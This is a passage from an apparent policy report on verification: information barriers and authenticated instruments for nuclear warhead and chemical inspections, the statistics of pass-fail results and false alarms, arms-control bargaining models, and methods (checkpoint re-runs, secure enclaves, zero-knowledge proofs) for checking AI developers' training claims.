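Here J is the number of energy channels, and p and p′ are a channel's counts before and after. The result should be about 1 if nothing has changed. A channel that went from 100 counts to 120 would contribute 400/220, or 1.8, while a rise to 160 would contribute 13.8.

The team tried this on a sodium iodide detector similar to the one in TRIS and detected both kinds of tampering it tested. The method checks the hardware, firmware and software together, whereas comparing the program with a trusted copy can miss changes outside the program. But a long series of tests will produce more false alarms unless the inspector adjusts the limit. The device also has to return to the inspector, which a host might refuse after a warhead measurement. Running the second series just before the measurement would avoid that problem but would not detect any later changes.

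### Seals, separation and erasure

Seals and tamper-indicating cases help each side tell whether anyone has opened a device since its last check. Checking them takes less work than inspecting every part again. Tolk wanted the best available seals on any device that nobody could examine after a sensitive measurement. Vavrek and colleagues, however, assumed that a state with private access to the equipment could defeat most seals, locks and passwords unnoticed.

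Physical separation limits what each part of a device can do. In TRIS, one processor handles the secret spectrum and another communicates with the user, with a barrier between them. A fault in the display then can't expose the spectrum, and the host and inspector can concentrate on the few connections that cross the barrier. The separation does add hardware that has to be checked.

If erasing the memory after a measurement leaves nothing secret in the device when it is switched off, the inspector could in principle examine it. But the host must believe that the memory is empty and that the device has no other memory. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that inspectors may need such access to have high confidence in a result. No host has yet consented to the measurement of classified items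 with a system that allows this access. Erasure also destroys evidence that might settle a dispute, as it does at a chemical plant.

### The trusted processors

Around 2000, Sandia built a "trusted processor" that served as the information barrier in both TRIS and TRADS. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that sharing the processor saved design costs and let the two systems use the same authentication procedures.

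VNIITF evaluated Sandia's processor and then began to develop its own. Kryukov and colleagues describe a design that runs a small assembly-code program without an operating system. Its circuit boards have only two layers, so an inspector can follow every connection without an X-ray. The case comes apart for inspection, but this makes it harder to shield against radio signals. VNIITF rejected the alternative of masking signals with deliberate interference, because an extra transmitter would make both sides more suspicious.

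In closed mode, opening the case clears the memory and cuts the power to the detectors. Sensors inside the case can do the same if they pick up a possible control signal. The result appears after a fixed time, because the length of the calculation could hint at the composition of the plutonium. An open mode like AVNG's lets inspectors see intermediate results from test sources. Changing modes resets the processor, so no one can read a closed measurement by switching to open mode.

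These features protect secrets well and make the device easier to inspect, but the design relies on a modern signal-processing chip that neither side can fully examine. Kryukov and colleagues accepted that such a chip might contain a hidden function and relied on the shielded case to stop anyone from activating it, but the case can't block a function that needs no outside signal.

### A processor from the 1970s

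Kütt and Glaser chose a chip that people can examine completely. The 6502, which was used in early home computers and arcade machines, has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Hobbyists have photographed its circuit, drawn a full diagram of it and built a working replica from separate transistors. The chip was also designed decades before anyone proposed such a warhead inspection, so its designers had no reason to sabotage one.

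The prototype consists of an Apple IIe computer, a sodium iodide detector and two custom circuit cards. Its program takes up about 4,000 bytes and makes the same 12-group template comparison that Glaser and colleagues used with punched cards. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times as the genuine item, then added a weak caesium source and measured it another 150 times as the fake. The two sets of scores did not overlap. Princeton Engineering put the cost of the design at about $250, so building many copies for random selection would be cheap.

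| System | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US six-attribute system | Intel 386 and 486 | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| Next-generation TRIS | AMD 586 with a programmable chip | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK–Norway barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| Kütt and Glaser's earlier prototype | Xilinx Zynq | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Kütt and Glaser's vintage prototype | 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

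The argument from age works only if the chip really is old or matches the original circuit. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so the two sides would have to check each chip. Kütt and Glaser planned to try high-resolution X-ray microscopy for this. Their cards also contain a ready-made power supply and a chip that turns the detector's pulses into numbers, and both need checking. Kütt and Glaser say separate parts could replace the power supply.

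### A barrier with no processor

Kowitt and colleagues removed the processor. Their circuit has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open one by one. Only 15 of them carry the raw detector signal.

The device sends pulses of neutrons through an object. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons arriving in an agreed time window and shows the total on a row of lights. For the test, the team counted neutrons in one window where uranium-235 absorbs them and in another where it does not, then divided the first count by the second. A secret uranium foil in the beam hid the object's own contribution.

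Highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372, and depleted uranium, which served as the fake, gave 0.482. The difference was six times its uncertainty. This was an easy comparison between thin plates at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team has not yet tested a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

The barrier covers only part of the equipment, so the detector, its power supply, the cables and the neutron generator also need authentication. The team used an oscilloscope to set the time windows and then disconnected it, so the two sides would need to trust the oscilloscope or verify the settings another way.

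### Modules from both sides

Sandia has recently tried to make complex devices acceptable by dividing them into simple modules. Polack and colleagues proposed a chain that might include a detector, a unit that sorts the signals into energy groups, a processor and a display. Data would flow only one way, so the processor could not control the detector, and the processor would receive only a limited number of energy groups. If the host and the inspector supplied alternating modules, each would control the inputs and outputs of the other's modules.

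*Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, by Brotz, Polack and colleagues, describes a barrier built around a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The design leaves out many of the unneeded functions of an ordinary processor. The two sides could approve the hardware once and reuse it for different measurements, though they would still have to check each new configuration.

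*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that divides responsibility more sharply. The host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each side also brings its own output unit. The host then knows what physical connections exist, and the inspector knows what calculation the device is supposed to perform.

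This division is sensible, but both sides still have to check the instrument. The host must make sure the firmware does not hide secrets in the permitted output, and the inspector must make sure the host's chip runs the firmware faithfully. Separate output units help with a narrower problem, since neither side has to trust the other's green light.

Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, in *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, used machine learning on commercial systems. Their software accepts data from common gamma detectors and identified weapons-grade material with over 90% accuracy. This approach would shorten development, but an error rate of even a few per cent would cause frequent disputes. It also relies on commercial detectors, which Polack and colleagues concluded have become harder to authenticate as manufacturers have added wireless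 links and smartphone interfaces.

### What a simple device cannot do

The 6502 is fast enough for a template comparison with 12 energy groups. VNIITF's processor had to perform at least 100 million calculations a second, mainly to find and analyze peaks in detailed gamma spectra. Kütt and Glaser's detector blurs a peak at 662 keV over about 45 keV. It could not separate the two plutonium peaks that AVNG-style systems use to test the plutonium's grade, which are less than 4 keV apart. Choosing very simple equipment therefore favours templates, which bring back the problems of storing a secret and trusting a reference warhead.

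Simple devices are also harder to adapt. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that measuring something different means physically changing their circuit, while a digital system needs only new settings. Polack and colleagues consider flexibility essential, because negotiators may change the permitted measurements and will not wait for engineers to develop a new device. But each added option gives both sides more to check. For a treaty with one fixed test, the simpler device seems better, and agreeing on that test before building the device would be easier than authenticating a general-purpose machine.

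### How much easier the OPCW's position is

MacArthur and colleagues distinguish "inspector-driven" systems, which the inspector builds and the host then certifies, from "host-driven" ones. The OPCW's GC-MS is inspector-driven, while the system the Russians saw at Los Alamos was host-driven.

Nuclear treaties have used inspector-owned equipment too, but only for simple neutron counts. Under the 1991 START treaty, the host could examine a sample set of detectors for up to 30 days before deciding whether to allow that model. According to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the host could also partly dismantle the sets that inspectors would use, with the inspectors present. The sets then stayed in the inspectors' tamper-proof containers. Each arriving team chose one and tested it with a small neutron source.

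The detectors checked that cruise missiles declared non-nuclear gave no more than a background reading. The limit was the average background count plus four times its square root, so a background of 400 gave a limit of 480. Both sides could see the numbers, because readings from a missile without a nuclear warhead could not reveal a warhead's design.

New START replaced that treaty and kept much of this arrangement. Vavrek and colleagues report that the host had eight hours to examine the equipment. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed storage under the inspectors' own locks and seals, which could be opened only with both sides present.

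Because the OPCW owns the instrument, it avoids most of the authentication problem, and its staff can examine the instrument again at their own laboratory after an inspection. Firms can accept this more easily because the hard disk detaches, so a firm can keep its data when the inspectors take back the rest of the instrument. A warhead host is less likely to accept this arrangement, because it would worry that the rest of the instrument might have retained information.

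A firm can try the public AMDIS software on its own samples, but this only tests performance and leaves the host's certification problem unsolved. Tolk's warning about hidden functions applies to the firm as much as to a nuclear inspector. The OPCW's system works because chemical firms accept the remaining risk, which a nuclear host would want to rule out.

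## What a yes-or-no result reveals and what it leaves unsettled

However good an instrument's hardware is, and even if both sides fully trust it, each result it displays reveals something about the item. Some results will also be wrong, and the instrument can test only what the host presents.

### How verdicts add up

One bit is the information someone gains from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. A red or green light can't convey more than that on average, and it usually conveys less. If inspectors are already 99% sure that an item will pass, the average is about 0.08 bits.

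Repeated tests disclose far more if the inspectors can change the threshold between tests. Suppose they know only that a warhead contains between 2 and 6 kg of plutonium, and it actually contains 4.3 kg. They then set each threshold in the middle of the remaining range.

| Test | Threshold | Result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 kg | Pass | 4–6 kg |
| 2 | 5 kg | Fail | 4–5 kg |
| 3 | 4.5 kg | Fail | 4–4.5 kg |
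| 4 | 4.25 kg | Pass | 4.25–4.5 kg |
| 5 | 4.375 kg | Fail | 4.25–4.375 kg |

Each test halves the range. Five tests reduce it from 4 kg to 125 g, and ten would reduce it to about 4 g if the instrument were accurate enough. Testing ten warheads of the same model once each, with a different threshold every time, would disclose as much as testing one warhead ten times.

A fixed threshold prevents this search. In the attribute systems MacArthur describes, the threshold is unclassified, so the host knows in advance what a pass will disclose.

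The parties also need to limit the number of tests, because measurements fluctuate and repeated results can reveal the mass. Suppose the threshold is 2 kg, the item contains 2.05 kg and the instrument's typical error is 0.1 kg. The item will pass about 69% of the time. Inspectors who saw 100 results could estimate the mass from the pass rate, with a typical error of only 13 g. Setting the threshold well below the expected mass avoids this, because almost every test then gives the same result, but it makes cheating easier.

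*Verification with Transfer* (2026) proves that the total information an observer gains from noisy answers is at most the number of answers times the capacity of each, plus whatever the observer learns from other sources. If a yes-or-no answer is wrong at random 10% of the time, its capacity is 0.53 bits, so 20 answers disclose at most 10.6 bits. The other sources may matter more, since inspectors can also see the container's size or how long a measurement takes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI verification, adds that a host must consider what a rival could infer from stored results with future tools.

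The number of tests that can safely be run depends on how much information the secret contains. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a way for banks to prove that their lending models meet set limits without disclosing the models. Ten pass-or-fail checks every quarter would disclose at most 40 bits a year, which is far too little, according to the paper, to reconstruct even a modest model. But 40 bits would be enough to determine four properties of a warhead to about one part in 1,000 each.

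In a blinded GC-MS, the library serves as the threshold. An inspector who could load any library before each run could gradually list a firm's chemicals without leaving blinded mode. The approval process for OCAD prevents this.

### Why most alarms can be false

The host mainly fears that a genuine item will fail, while the inspector mainly fears that a fake will pass. MacArthur and colleagues therefore wanted all parties to agree on one set of acceptable error rates. But even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false if violations are rare.

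Suppose inspectors test 10,000 items and 1% of them violate the treaty. The test detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant items. It produces 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that any one alarm is correct:

P(violation | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 15%

The table shows how this chance changes with the two rates, if the test still detects 90% of violations.

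| False-positive rate | 1 item in 100 violates | 1 item in 1,000 violates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 2% |
| 1% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

In the first example, a pass lowers the chance of a violation from 1% to about 0.1%, because only 10 of the 9,415 items that pass are violations.

More than half of the OPCW's first 18 sampling inspections at Schedule 2 sites produced a false positive, so its inspectors had good reason to look for an innocent explanation first. But in the example, an inspector who dismissed every alarm would be right 85% of the time and miss every violation.

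### Settling a doubtful alarm

The barrier keeps secret the data that would explain an alarm, so the two sides need another way to find out what went wrong, and each alternative has a drawback.

A second hidden test reveals the least. If its errors are independent of the first test's, repeating the example's test on all 585 flagged items would flag 81 of the 90 violations again but only about 25 of the 495 compliant items. The chance that a twice-flagged item is a violation would rise to 77%. But nine violations would pass the second test, so the parties must decide whether one pass is enough to clear an item.

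Errors in repeated tests are often not independent. If a harmless by-product resembles a scheduled chemical, the same GC-MS will probably give the same wrong result every time. The second test should therefore use a different method, such as another type of column or, for a warhead, neutrons instead of gamma rays.

A stricter form of the OPCW's "new blinded" mode would report only whether an unscheduled chemical fits better. At chemical plants, this would clear many firms, but it would not help a firm whose by-product was new and absent from every library. A commercial library also contains more compounds that might resemble a real agent, so the software could wrongly dismiss a correct match.

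Supervised disclosure settles more cases than a yes-or-no result alone. A firm can agree to let inspectors run the instrument in open mode, and a nuclear host could use a mask to reveal only part of a punched-card template. The host should decide what it is willing to disclose before any alarm, because refusing afterwards will look like guilt even if the host is protecting a legitimate secret.

An outside laboratory can resolve doubts about a few millilitres of liquid, but a warhead can't be sent to a neutral laboratory, and the host would have to trust the laboratory's staff with the warhead's design.

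If none of these methods resolves an ambiguous result, governments have to decide what it means. *Technology and politics*, a chapter from a Cold War study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that such judgments are subjective and depend on the political atmosphere. A satellite photograph or an odd seismic signal can identify suspicious activity, but officials who already distrust the other state will read more into the evidence.

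The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show how hard it can be to agree on a follow-up procedure. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some signals would have required an inspection. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Each inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

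### What the test never reaches

A yes-or-no result applies only to the item the host presents. If a state hides warheads in a tunnel, even a perfect test of its declared warheads will not find them. Nor will testing declared items reveal a reactor at an undeclared plant.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that an early version of the IAEA's safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In every known case, other states discovered the programme or the government abandoned it before it produced a weapon. The IAEA later gained wider powers to investigate suspect sites, often on tips from national intelligence agencies, and Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system.

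A state that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a fake warhead and a 20% chance of finding a secret store. Raising the chance of detecting a fake warhead to 99% does not deter a state that uses a secret store. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same argument about AI, where a check on declared systems would not reveal secret ones.

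Barriers can still help indirectly, because a host may let inspectors into a suspect site more readily if their instruments hide irrelevant information. But someone has to identify the site first, which usually takes intelligence work or inspectors with wide freedom to look around.

### The transparency–security trade-off

That freedom creates what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the main obstacle to arms control. They reason that arming is wasteful because two rivals could agree to the outcome an arms race would produce and save the cost of the weapons. Fear of cheating is only part of the reason rivals rarely do this, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn how to attack them.

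In their model, a monitoring state faces a rival that might arm. In each round the monitor either starts a conflict, such as a war or an arms race, or offers a division of the issues in dispute. The rival decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm secretly. A deal must first make secret arming unattractive:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one round, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, and G is how much better off the rival would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The factor δ, which is less than 1, gives later rounds less weight. The left side is the reward the rival can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected net gain.

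When the rival admits monitors, the deal must also be safe for it:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what the monitor could gain from a conflict by using what it has learned. N is the rival's position once it has the new weapons, and V is its position without a deal. The right side is everything the two states have to share. If monitoring raises W too much, no division can satisfy both states, and the monitor will prefer to attack.

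The table applies both conditions to the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, N = 9 and V = 2. The total to share is 10. Without access to the rival's territory, the monitor would get 7 from a conflict. The rival loses whatever the monitor gains from access.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Chance needed | W | Left side of second condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 54% | 7.0 | Does not apply | No deal: secret arming pays |
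| Unrestricted inspections | 95% | 65% | 8.0 | 10.53 | No deal: attacking pays |
| Inspections with a barrier | 70% | 55% | 7.1 | 9.72 | Deal possible |

In the model, if access gave the monitor no military advantage, the two states could always find a workable, though not necessarily perfect, level of monitoring, even if cheating were very tempting.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false positives. They say that a modest rate would not change their results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state might comply and be punished anyway. The base-rate example suggests that this omission is serious for instruments that hide the evidence needed to clear an alarm.

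### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have helped the United States in its efforts to overthrow him, and it had already placed spies in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals to allow inspections as evidence of hidden weapons.

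Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. Limiting armies or aircraft would have required inspections, and the powers reached no agreement to do so. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

The third case comes closest to an information barrier. The United States opened talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by proposing inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union rejected this, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept it either. In the second round, the United States proposed inspecting one missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987, partly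 because of the sensor and partly because Soviet leaders had concluded that their military was exaggerating the risks of inspection.

These cases show that governments took the trade-off seriously, but they are weaker evidence of how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arms racing the trade-off caused.

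Other researchers put more weight on politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing to make a deal before the technical problem of safe monitoring matters. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She accepts the trade-off but adds that political upheaval in a rival state can make an agreement more likely, because a government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure and may then risk a deal with intrusive monitoring.

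Baker is more optimistic about secrecy. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. This shows that states will sometimes give up valuable secrets. But these examples come from agreements that succeeded, so they probably make the problem look more manageable than it generally is.

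### How far barriers relax the trade-off

In the model, a barrier lets τ rise without raising W as much. It helps most when inspectors already know where to look and the measurement itself would reveal the secret, as with a warhead in a container or a mixture in a reactor.

Missile tests during the Cold War show what can happen without an information barrier. The radio signals from a test flight helped the other side measure how much weight a missile could carry, which the SALT II treaty limited, and also estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The two governments agreed that each could encrypt its signals unless this impeded verification. According to SIPRI, this poorly defined rule led to one of their most serious disputes over compliance. An information barrier could have released only the agreed figure, but both governments would have had to trust a device that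 received all the data.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) argues that new monitoring technology can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage. One factor is whether a state can demonstrate control over the information collected. By that standard, a barrier with an undetected function would be worse than none, because the host would have let it measure things the host would never have shown an inspector.

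A neutral organisation can act as a human barrier by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complies. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but a state may doubt that the organisation is impartial or can keep out spies, as Iraq had reason to.

Information barriers don't change how much risk a government will accept. Daley describes a possible cycle in which a host restricts access because it fears espionage, opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, and those demands increase the fear of espionage. A zero-knowledge proof can limit what each check discloses, but governments still have to agree on how much doubt to tolerate and who will judge an ambiguous result.

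The greatest difficulty is that inspectors learn a lot before they use the instrument. They see roads, guards, buildings and working routines, and they see more of these when searching for undeclared items than when visiting declared ones. In Iraq, a blinded instrument could have hidden the contents of a sample, but inspectors would still have had to walk through Saddam Hussein's palaces to collect it.

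## Checking AI training claims without disclosing the model

An AI developer trains a model by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Weapons inspectors can sample a reactor or put a warhead in front of a detector, but most of the evidence of how a developer trained a model consists of files that the developer could have altered.

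Leaked model weights would also do more damage than a leaked gamma spectrum or full GC-MS result, because anyone who copies the weights has the finished product rather than only clues to it.

### What a developer might have to prove

The simplest claim is that training used less than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ calculations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Both relied on developers' own reports, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang).

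A developer might also have to show which data it used or left out. Leaving something out is harder to prove, because the inspector has to account for all the training data instead of finding one item in it.

A third claim is that the model inspectors tested is the one the developer trained and the one its customers use. Inspectors need to know this because a safety test is of little use if the developer submitted one model for testing and released another.

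*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes how a developer can attach such claims to a model. The developer lists the datasets, code versions, settings and chips, and signs the list together with a hash of the model file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). A customer can then confirm that the claims belong to that exact file. But the signature shows only who made the claims, not whether they are true.

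Undeclared work is a separate problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides it into secret work in known data centres and work in undeclared data centres.

The weights, training data and code have to stay hidden during verification, as do customers' prompts if the same chips serve the public. The training method may also be secret, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training generally disclose it, because the inspector has to know which procedure the proof covers.

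### Committing to a run and repeating parts of it

The most direct check is to repeat some of the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the basic scheme, which works like this when the files have to stay secret:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and records which data it used between checkpoints.
2. It gives the inspectors a hash of each checkpoint and data record. These hashes are commitments, like the hash of the punched card in warhead verification.
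3. The inspectors choose some segments of the run at random.
4. The developer takes the files for those segments to a facility that both sides trust, and the facility repeats the calculations.
5. If the result matches the next checkpoint, the segment passes.

Inspectors can then add up the computing time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified work accounts for 7 million of them, the developer could not have secretly carried out a run there that needed 1 million.

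In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a version of this scheme on language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters. At every training step, their program records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with a hash of the data. It links each record to the one before, so the trainer can't insert or remove a step later. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. The system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory use.

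The fingerprint takes little computation because the program first multiplies the weights by a fixed random matrix, which reduces them to a much smaller set of numbers. A false update must either change many weights, which makes the random re-runs more likely to detect it, or show up in the fingerprint.

An earlier statistical method by Choi and colleagues (2023) used the fact that a language model briefly performs unusually well on data it was recently trained on, so its checkpoints show roughly when each item was used. In Liu and Sharma's tests, this method could not reliably detect data that the trainer had secretly added. Their own system almost always detected additions, removals and substitutions in the amounts that other researchers had found sufficient to corrupt a model.

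Liu and Sharma designed the system to make published research easier to trust, and it hides less than a treaty would require. The inspector needs the finished weights, and also needs the training data to confirm that the trainer left something out. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's output, which is reasonable for a university research group but much less so for a government.

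A re-run may also fail to match the original exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing identical results slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. For one common way of splitting a large model among chips, the available settings for forcing identical results reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. *OVIG* (2026) instead accepts small differences up to a limit set by experiment, which is as hard to set as the tolerance in a warhead template.

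The shared facility is the hardest part to provide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". In a 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya tries to do without such infrastructure. An isolated room at the host's site would contain at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each would repeat the same calculation, and no result could leave the room unless the clusters' results matched.

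Any chip fast enough to repeat AI training is too complex for anyone to examine fully. Cankaya's design therefore uses a much simpler device to give the fast chip its inputs but not the result that the host has claimed. Without that result, a compromised chip can't fake a match.

### How many segments to check

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so inspectors would take a sample. If a run has n segments, m of them are false and the inspectors repeat k at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

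P = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, suppose a run has 1,000 segments, 10 of them are false and the inspectors repeat 50. The first segment they pick has a 990/1,000 chance of being genuine, the second a 989/999 chance if the first was genuine, and so on. Multiplying all 50 chances gives 60%, so the inspectors have a 40% chance of picking a false segment.

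| False segments, out of 1,000 | 10 repeated | 50 repeated | 200 repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 65% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding violations that take up much of a run, such as a large amount of disguised computation, but poor at finding brief ones, such as a small batch of forbidden data used once. The developer must hand over all the hashes before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose, or it could prepare genuine files for those segments alone.

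For very large sets of records, the number of checks needed depends on the fraction that is false and hardly at all on the total. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance of finding at least one false record as 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, where f is the fraction that is false and k is the number of checks. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

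### Secure enclaves and sealed enclosures

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor. It runs a program without letting the computer's owner see the data, then signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Scher and Thiergart suggest using enclaves to test models. The developer would load the weights, the inspectors would load their test questions, and the enclave would run only code that both had approved. If the enclave also reported a hash of the weights, the inspectors could compare it with hashes from the training run and from the servers that customers use. This would establish whether the tested model was the same one that was trained and deployed, without revealing it to the inspectors.

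Enclaves are already available on NVIDIA's AI chips. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, call the method fast but note that users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. *OVIG* cites research in which AI programs on such hardware remained exposed to flaws in the chip and attacks from the surrounding computer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. These doubts matter more when two rival governments have to rely on a chip designed by a company in one of their countries than when a company wants to reassure its customers.

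Another proposal puts the trusted part outside the AI chip, in a separate processor that sits beside it in a sealed enclosure. This processor counts the chip's calculations and records hashes of the training data. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such a device could also support a claim that a developer did *not* carry out some operation, by accounting for all the computing.

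*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a simpler enclosure, which only shows signs of tampering, could be ready for use within one to three years. Adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years. An enclosure that could resist an open attack by a government would be a separate and much harder project.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, no one would have to trust a chip or let outsiders handle the company's files. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined what a zero-knowledge proof of training should guarantee. The developer's computer converts the training calculations into equations and commits to every intermediate value. It then answers random challenges, and a false value would almost certainly break one of the equations.

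The proofs can be short because they let the inspector check a large sum in a few steps. In one common technique, the developer proves a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms left to check. The inspector does little computation, but the developer still has to process every term.

Xia and colleagues explain why the proof is so computationally demanding. Its equations use exact whole numbers, often hundreds of bits long, whereas AI chips are built for short, approximate ones. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For one step in adjusting a 7-billion-parameter model, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the calculation fitted on one chip only because the program handled the model layer by layer.

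The table shows results that Xia and colleagues collected. The teams used different hardware and security levels, so the times are only roughly comparable. A token is a word or part of a word.

| What the proof covers | Largest model (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a model with 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| Text that a model generated | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |
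| One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| One training example, with privacy protection | 11 million | Up to 8.5 seconds |
| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 2 minutes 11 seconds |

Proofs about a model's *use* have become fairly practical. For generated text, a vendor proved 53 tokens a second on a single chip. Proofs about training are much less practical. The fine-tuning method in the table changes only a small add-on to an existing model, yet each proof took about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covered. At four minutes per proof, one chip would need about four weeks to prove 10,000 steps. Training a leading model from scratch takes millions of steps and changes all of its hundreds of billions of parameters.

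Such proofs can enforce detailed rules. The design in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) produces a proof that fails if the developer uses an example from outside the permitted data, skips a step or changes the settings. The proof does not reveal the examples. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any agreed calculation on the data and weights, with a proof that the answer is right.

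In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the computation needed to prove the training by proving the finished model's score on a test. The auditor chooses a type of test, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then reveals the questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

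The method takes the same amount of computation however long the training took, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, and the last row of the table comes from those times. The method can prove that a model refuses dangerous requests at a certain rate, or that the tested weights match a published hash. It can't show how much computing power the developer used, and it shows little about the data.

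Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that developers could prove full training runs if inspectors challenged only a few steps. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the model's design, data and initial weights. During training it would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, while devices on the network cables recorded hashes of the traffic between computers. When the inspectors challenged a step, the developer would repeat it in private and prove that the result agreed with all these hashes, without revealing even the model's design.

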